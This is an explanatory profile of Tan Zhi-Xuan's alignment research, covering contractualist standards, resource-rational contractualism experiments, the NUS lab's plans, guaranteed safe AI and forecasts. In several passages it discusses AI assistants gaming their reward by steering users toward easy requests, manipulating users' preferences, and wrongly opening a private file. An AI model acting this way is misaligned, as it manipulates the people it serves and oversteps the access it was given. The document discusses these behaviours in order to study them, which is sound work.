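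Xuan accepted the argument for environments in which trades are reversible and opportunities to trade keep coming up. Their counterexample involved two people, John and David, who both want to live. John gains nothing by giving up his life now in return for a favourable trade later. Xuan thought that many choices about how to live and what kind of society to have are also irreversible. They also imagined John and David dying on a desert island where a rescue boat with one free place might arrive, and expected bargaining to break down and one to kill the other. This case is less convincing, because both might do better by drawing lots than by fighting, provided they could make each other honour the result.

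Incomplete preferences might also make AI safer. An assistant that is rewarded for how well it carries out each request, and tries to maximise the total, has an incentive to steer people towards easy requests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose an assistant that has complete preferences about how to handle a given series of requests, but none about which series it receives. It would work hard on each task without trying to influence what people ask for next. They acknowledge that it remains unclear how to build this at scale.

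### A good assistant

The third assumption, that an AI should satisfy its user's preferences, fails over long periods because preferences change. Some changes come from learning, and an AI could allow for these by considering what the person would want if they knew more. But preferences also change through drift, deliberate effort or addiction, and then it isn't clear which preferences should count. An AI that serves only current preferences might also change them so that they are easier to satisfy. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that expressed preferences alone are not enough to tell a system that respects people from one that has shaped what they want.

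Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each system to normative standards, the criteria for good conduct in its role. A good assistant admits it is unsure what the user wants. When a choice is as hard as the one between the two jobs, the assistant helps the user think without pushing them towards an answer. It lets the user's values change but does not manipulate the user, and it may refuse to help them hurt others.

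The paper argues that developers already do something like this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training steers the model towards the kind they rate highly. The raters usually judge how helpful, harmless or truthful an answer is, not which answer they would like for themselves, although developers often describe the process as learning human preferences. The ratings are therefore evidence about a standard, which is the real target. This is one of the paper's best points, because it shows that the proposal can start with existing training methods. It also means that much depends on who writes the standard. *A Matter of Principle?*, by Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling, argues that telling AI to be helpful, honest and harmless gives too little guidance when several parties are involved, and lacks the right kind of justification.

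### Why not add everyone's preferences together?

The theoretical case for combining preferences comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that everyone has a utility function, that they share the same beliefs, and that the AI maximises expected utility too. If the AI must also prefer any option that everyone prefers, its utility function has to be a weighted sum of theirs:

$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x)$$

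Someone who cannot choose between the two jobs has no utility function to put into the sum. Even if everyone had one, the theorem would not justify any particular choice of weights. In practice, developers also tend to combine the wrong judgments. If most raters don't notice a certain kind of demeaning image, training on the majority verdict will teach the model to allow it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest sometimes giving more weight to the people most at risk, who may also know more about the harm.

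They also object on political grounds. A single AI that planned for all of humanity would face the same shortage of information and computing power that economists have long identified in central planning. No developer would have an incentive to build an impartial one, since even companies with public-spirited missions must raise money and obey their governments. They warn that the likelier result is a "tyranny of creator values".

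Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather have many AI systems, each following standards negotiated by the people it affects. People who disagree about the good life can still agree on shared rules. If they cannot agree, they can often use separate systems, or an AI can follow the norms they would probably have agreed to. The difficult cases are when one group's AI harms another group and the two still disagree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope that people would at least negotiate minimum safety standards, but they don't show why this would happen, and powerful groups may prefer no agreement. They also leave open what makes an agreement fair. They present the paper as a broad research agenda and do not claim to prove any of its theses.

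### Agreement on a budget

Even willing parties can't negotiate every decision an AI makes. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin et al., 2025) proposes ways to approximate agreement with fewer resources. Sydney Levine, a psychologist who studies moral judgment, led the work. Xuan was a co-author, along with Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, and Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University.

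Bringing the affected people together to negotiate takes the most effort. An AI could instead simulate their negotiation, consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way, or apply a rule that summarises earlier agreements. It should use the easier methods for routine decisions and the more demanding ones when a case is unusual or the stakes are high. For example, if a town bans noise after 10 pm but every neighbour has agreed to a late New Year's Eve party, an AI that understands what the ban is for could see that an exception is reasonable.

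Levine and colleagues offer one way to formalise the choice. They measure the value of an arrangement by multiplying together everyone's gains from it, a method that comes from the mathematician John Nash. The AI then picks the method $m$ with the highest expected value after costs:

$$\max_m \; E\left[\prod_{i=1}^{N}\Delta u_i(x_m) - C(m,x_m)\right]$$

Here $\Delta u_i(x_m)$ is what person $i$ gains from the arrangement $x_m$ that the method produces, and $C$ is the cost of using the method. Suppose a rule would give two people gains of 9 and 1, while a simulated negotiation would give them 4 each. The products are 9 and 16, so the negotiated result is better, although its total gain is smaller. If $C$ is 1 for the rule and 3 for the simulation, the net values are 8 and 13, so the simulation is still the better method. If the rule also gave both people 4, its net value would be 15, and it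 would be better than the simulation.

This formula uses the utilities that Xuan had criticised a year earlier. Levine and colleagues say much of their account would also work with another measure of benefit, but they do not develop one.

They tested the idea on four language models with 240 short cases that an AI agent might face. In the easy half, following the usual rule was right. In the hard half, breaking the rule would benefit everyone, including the person it protects. One case asks whether to open a protected file belonging to a research collaborator whom nobody can reach. Models told to apply rules used little computation but did badly on the hard cases. Models told to simulate a negotiation were almost always right but used the most computation. Models told to choose a method first fell in between on both accuracy and computation, and the smallest model, o4-mini, seemed to benefit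 most from this approach.

The near-perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team wrote the correct answers and, in the hard cases, defined them by what the affected people would agree to. The negotiation prompt therefore gave the models the criterion for a correct answer. Real cases are also riskier, because an AI that wrongly assumes the collaborator would agree opens a private file without permission.

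The approach grew out of a theory of human moral thinking that Levine, Chater and Tenenbaum set out with Fiery Cushman in *Resource-rational contractualism* (2024). The theory drew 27 commentaries in 2026, several of which matter for AI even though they are mainly about people. Lloyd argues in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism* that the theory struggles to explain moral judgments about animals and future generations. An AI that relied on agreement would face a similar problem, since neither group can negotiate. Mullen and Bauman point to evidence in *Justice, egocentrism, and resource-rational contractualism* that self-centredness limits people's ability to imagine negotiations. In *What is Morality for?*, Lieder, Cheung and Maier compare contractualism with the rival view that morality serves to bring about the best overall consequences.

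In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin, who had both worked on the AI paper, address alignment directly and recommend a modified version of resource-rational contractualism centred on impartial deliberation. The change matters because people with good alternatives can hold out for more in a negotiation, so a faithful simulation of one would reproduce their advantage. Levine, Chater and colleagues use the commentaries to revise the theory in *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism*. In *Contractualist moral cognition needs a legalese-of-thought*, Chandra and Kleiman-Weiner note that the theory also needs a formal account of how the mind represents a contract. They suggest probabilistic programs, the same kind of model that Xuan uses for goals and plans.

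## The NUS laboratory and the case for model-based AI

At the National University of Singapore, Xuan is trying to combine the algorithms from MIT with the contractualist philosophy. They started there in August 2025 as a Presidential Young Professor, an assistant professorship. According to the university, they also hold a joint post as a research scientist at A\*STAR's Institute of High Performance Computing. Their programme depends on model-based AI, which plans and draws inferences using an explicit model of the world and of other people, rather than learned responses alone.

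Xuan runs the CoSI lab, whose full name varies by source. Xuan's website and CoSI Lab's *Recruiting* use "Cooperative Intelligence & Systems". NUS Computing's *Artificial Intelligence Research Groups* and a speaker biography on platform.coop use "Cooperative Systems & Intelligence", which fits the abbreviation better.

In autumn 2025, Xuan taught a weekly reading seminar for graduate students. The course page (CoSI Lab, 2025) describes an approach that treats both people and AI as roughly rational agents who act on good reasons. The course first covered how one person infers another's goals, then assistance, teamwork and teaching, and finally how people with different interests cooperate through norms, institutions and negotiation. Anyone hoping to join Xuan's research group had to complete a final project.

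### Three aims

Xuan set out the lab's plans in a start-up grant proposal, *Scaling a Rational Approach to Cooperative Intelligence*. The first aim is to build assistants that reliably help one person. The main planned example is WebAssistant, a browser extension that would carry out tasks on websites. Xuan would first design a notation, the Web Agent Planning Language, for describing websites in enough detail to plan with. WebAssistant would use these descriptions to infer what the user wants from their clicks and words, as CLIPS does in its mazes, and then to plan the steps. If someone comparing two flights typed "book the earlier one", which could mean the earlier departure or the one they looked at first, the assistant could detect the ambiguity and ask before it reached the payment page.

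Someone has to write the models, which is difficult because there are many websites and they change constantly. Xuan leaves automating that work until the third year.

The second aim is to build agents that can work in teams, institutions and societies. A planned framework called MMBayes would model some people in more detail than others. For example, a delivery robot crossing a busy station might track the goals of the colleague it is meeting but treat the crowd mostly as moving obstacles. Xuan also wants these agents to understand norms and institutional roles, which would extend the earlier work on norm learning.

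The third aim is to help people deliberate and negotiate. In scientific peer review, reviewers argue for and against publishing a paper, and a meta-reviewer weighs what they wrote. AutoMeta would analyse the reviewers' arguments and draft the final judgment. It would also give Xuan real deliberation to study, which their contractualist proposal needs.

The timetable has a prototype of the web language in the first year, an open-source WebAssistant in the second, a first full version of MMBayes in the third, and AutoMeta six months after that. A\*STAR's and the university's profiles of Xuan mention no release of these systems, and A\*STAR's list of publications has nothing from 2026. WebAssistant is not due until 2027, so it is too early to judge the plan by its software.

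The lab's third aim has so far produced more public work, in the form of theory. Xuan was a lead author, with Joe Edelman and others, of *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), which proposes aligning AI and institutions together, using "thick models of value" that can separate lasting values from passing preferences. In a January 2026 talk for the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Updates in Cooperative AI* series, Xuan discussed research on automated negotiation and market intermediaries, which might resolve conflicts of interest very efficiently. They argued that such tools need a thicker account of human values to preserve much of what matters to people. Xuan taught related material in Toronto in August 2026 (Cooperative AI Foundation, *‘Cooperative AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap*, 2026).

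### Guaranteed safe AI

Xuan's case for explicit models is partly about safety. Engineers usually test an AI system and fix the failures they find, but they cannot test every situation it will meet. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a position paper to which Xuan contributed, describes a family of approaches that aim for quantitative guarantees instead. These approaches have three components:

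- A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification, provided the world model is right.

For a warehouse robot, the guarantee might be that the probability of hitting someone is below one in a million per hour.

Xuan wrote sections on probabilistic programming and model-based planning. A probabilistic program can serve as the world model because it sets out the system's assumptions, and how uncertain each one is, in a form that people can read and correct. A planner uses that model to choose actions, which gives the verifier a definite plan to check.

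The proviso about the world model matters a great deal, because a proof that assumes a warehouse has no forklifts doesn't apply if it has them. In online comments, Xuan has argued that people can build very large models that remain understandable. Their examples were the Unity game engine, Pixar's rendering software and GLEAMviz, which simulates how epidemics spread around the world. No single person understands all of such a model, but engineers can still inspect and improve its parts. Xuan conceded that readable models might perform worse at some tasks, such as picking out low-level visual patterns, and that software for writing such models automatically was at an early stage. Language models have since become much better at programming, so they may help to build the models Xuan wants, even though Xuan distrusts them as assistants.

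On 10 July 2025, Xuan spoke to a seminar series on guaranteed safe AI. The abstract (Lummis, 2025, *GSAI Seminar July 2025*) connects the approach to systems that infer what people want. It presents SIPS as an architecture in which a language model, as in CLIPS, only scores the person's words. Xuan also said this gave much higher success rates than language models alone, but the assigned readings were the papers on SIPS, CLIPS and norm learning, all published by 2024.

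These methods are still some way from guaranteeing that an assistant will do what a person wants. If CLIPS estimates a 95 per cent probability that someone wants the blue gem, that figure depends on its model of how the person plans and speaks. A verifier could prove that the assistant acts correctly given this estimate, but not that the estimate is right.

### Early doubts about deep learning

Xuan came to appreciate older approaches to AI only after starting their doctorate, when they began learning about symbolic planning and programming languages. In their 2020 talk on philosophical pluralism, they said deep learning had too much influence on alignment research. Rohin Shah asked why this was "undue", arguing that researchers with no other evidence should give a lot of attention to the most successful approach.

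Xuan agreed with that as a starting point, but gave three reasons for thinking the field had gone too far. First, fashions in AI change, and researchers had been just as excited about expert systems in the 1980s and about a family of Bayesian methods around 2010. Second, researchers seemed to follow the fashion against their own judgment. At a debate at the 2019 AAAI conference, most of the audience voted against continuing to focus mainly on machine learning, yet most of the papers that year were about machine learning. Third, prominent researchers such as Stuart Russell, Gary Marcus and Josh Tenenbaum thought AI needed symbolic and Bayesian methods too. Xuan expected progress to come from combining these methods with neural networks, as DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo had done, and so thought it less important to make purely neural systems safe.

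Shah's position has held up better. The most capable AI systems of 2026 are built around large neural networks, and alignment was a small field with good reason to study the technology that companies would deploy. If more alignment researchers had followed Xuan's advice, fewer would now understand those systems.

But Xuan was partly right about combinations. In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory. The Quantum Insider (November 2026) reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* that the startup's research system, which ran an Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. According to Scott Aaronson's *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026), the proof has a certificate from Lean, a conventional program that checks every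 logical step. A neural network found the argument and symbolic software verified it, much as in guaranteed safe AI. Mathematics is an unusually easy case, though, because the verifier does not need a model of the physical world.

### Are language models too unreliable?

In the grant proposal, Xuan assumes that language models alone are too unreliable to be good assistants, because they struggle to plan and to infer what people think. On planning, Xuan cites Kambhampati and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that language models can't plan by themselves but can help other software plan. On inferring mental states, Xuan cites a 2025 paper they co-wrote with Kim, Sclar and colleagues. NUS Computing's *From Frustrated Commands to Cooperative Partners* (2025) makes a similar case for a general audience, largely by comparing CLIPS with GPT-4V. The article calls GPT-4V state of the art, although OpenAI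 had released it two years earlier.

The claim about planning now looks too strong. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. It is hard to see how an agent could finish a task of that length without planning in some useful sense.

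The claim about reliability has better support. Without help, the agents still failed at more than half of those tasks, and their performance varied greatly with the type of work. The success rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing code that serves models to users. In a January 2026 talk, Xuan called this kind of unevenness the "jaggedness" of generative AI.

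But weaknesses in language models do not show that Xuan's alternative would do better. SIPS and CLIPS have worked on puzzles and simulated households, where someone has already written down every object and possible action. An agent that finishes about half of its research tasks may be more useful than a dependable one that cannot start them. WebAssistant would be a much better test because it would have to work on the same websites as its competitors.

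Recent evidence on inferring goals is more favourable to Xuan. *ProToM* (Bortoletto, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), co-authored by Lance Ying, who developed CLIPS with Xuan, presents a system that advises several agents on how to help one another. The system infers each agent's goal by inverse planning, then gives the advice with the highest expected benefit across the goals that remain plausible. The team compared it with language and reasoning models in the gem maze and in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. The language models often gave mistimed or unsuitable advice. Agents advised by ProToM succeeded more often and finished sooner, and human users consistently preferred it.

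Both games have simple, known rules, which suits inverse planning, and the test used language models older than the best available in late 2026. The result is good evidence for inverse planning where an accurate model already exists, but weaker evidence about an assistant on the open web.

### Forecasts from 2024

Xuan's timelines for AI were longer than those of many people at the leading companies. In the 2024 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Xuan called artificial general intelligence too vague a term and preferred to ask when AI could automate 50 to 80 per cent of the existing industrial economy. They guessed that this would take a decade or two, or more. Much of the economy depends on physical work, and Xuan thought people underrated how much intelligence movement requires. They also expected regulation and other social obstacles to keep some of the technology out of use. It is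 too early to test this forecast, and progress in software agents is only indirect evidence about it, because Xuan's main argument concerns robots.

They also doubted that AI would automate science by 2028, even if that meant only generating ideas and planning experiments. This forecast could still prove correct, but it now looks less likely. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture shows that AI can already produce important ideas in at least one field. But mathematics and AI research happen largely on computers, and Xuan expected the experiments themselves to remain slow. AI could therefore automate much of the thinking in some sciences by 2028 while laboratory work still depends on people.

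Xuan's third forecast was about office work. They thought AI could take over jobs that tolerate mistakes, such as some copywriting. But they did not think that scaling up language models was on course to reach the 95 to 99 per cent reliability that more exacting jobs might require. Long tasks make this standard hard to meet because errors accumulate. If a task has 20 steps, each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time, and nobody corrects mistakes along the way, the chance of getting through all of them is

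$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$$

The agent would need a success rate of about 99.7 per cent at each step to finish the whole task 95 per cent of the time. Agents that correct their own mistakes can finish as often with a lower success rate per step.

OpenAI's 46 per cent is far below Xuan's threshold and so supports the forecast, although research is harder than most office work. The trend is less favourable to the forecast, since the success rate doubled in seven months. Xuan also said that new hybrid systems might reach the threshold, perhaps quickly. Today's agents combine language models with software tools and extensive further training, so if one reaches 99 per cent, people could reasonably disagree about whether scaling was responsible.

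### Public roles

Xuan has taken part in AI policy in Singapore but is critical of its political system. In July 2023, the government invited them to a workshop on the second version of its national AI strategy. They also contributed to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026*, which sets out global priorities for AI safety research and followed an international meeting in May 2026. On The Cognitive Revolution, Xuan described Singapore as state capitalist and themselves as one of its more anti-establishment citizens. They said that growing up there had made them favour decentralised approaches to alignment, and that the country's economic success did not justify long political imprisonment.

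Much of their other public work is with non-profits. From 2022 to 2024, Xuan mentored researchers in the summer fellowship run by PIBBSS (now Principles of Intelligence), which studies intelligent behaviour in biological and social systems. The projects covered social norms, the philosophy of AI, and safety guarantees for agents based on language models. Xuan has also advised PIBBSS, and the Cooperative AI Foundation listed them as a board member in January 2026. They also advise the Meaning Alignment Institute, where three of their fellow lead authors on *Full-Stack Alignment* work. Outside AI, Xuan sits on the board of Welfare Matters, which promotes the welfare of farmed animals in Southeast Asia.
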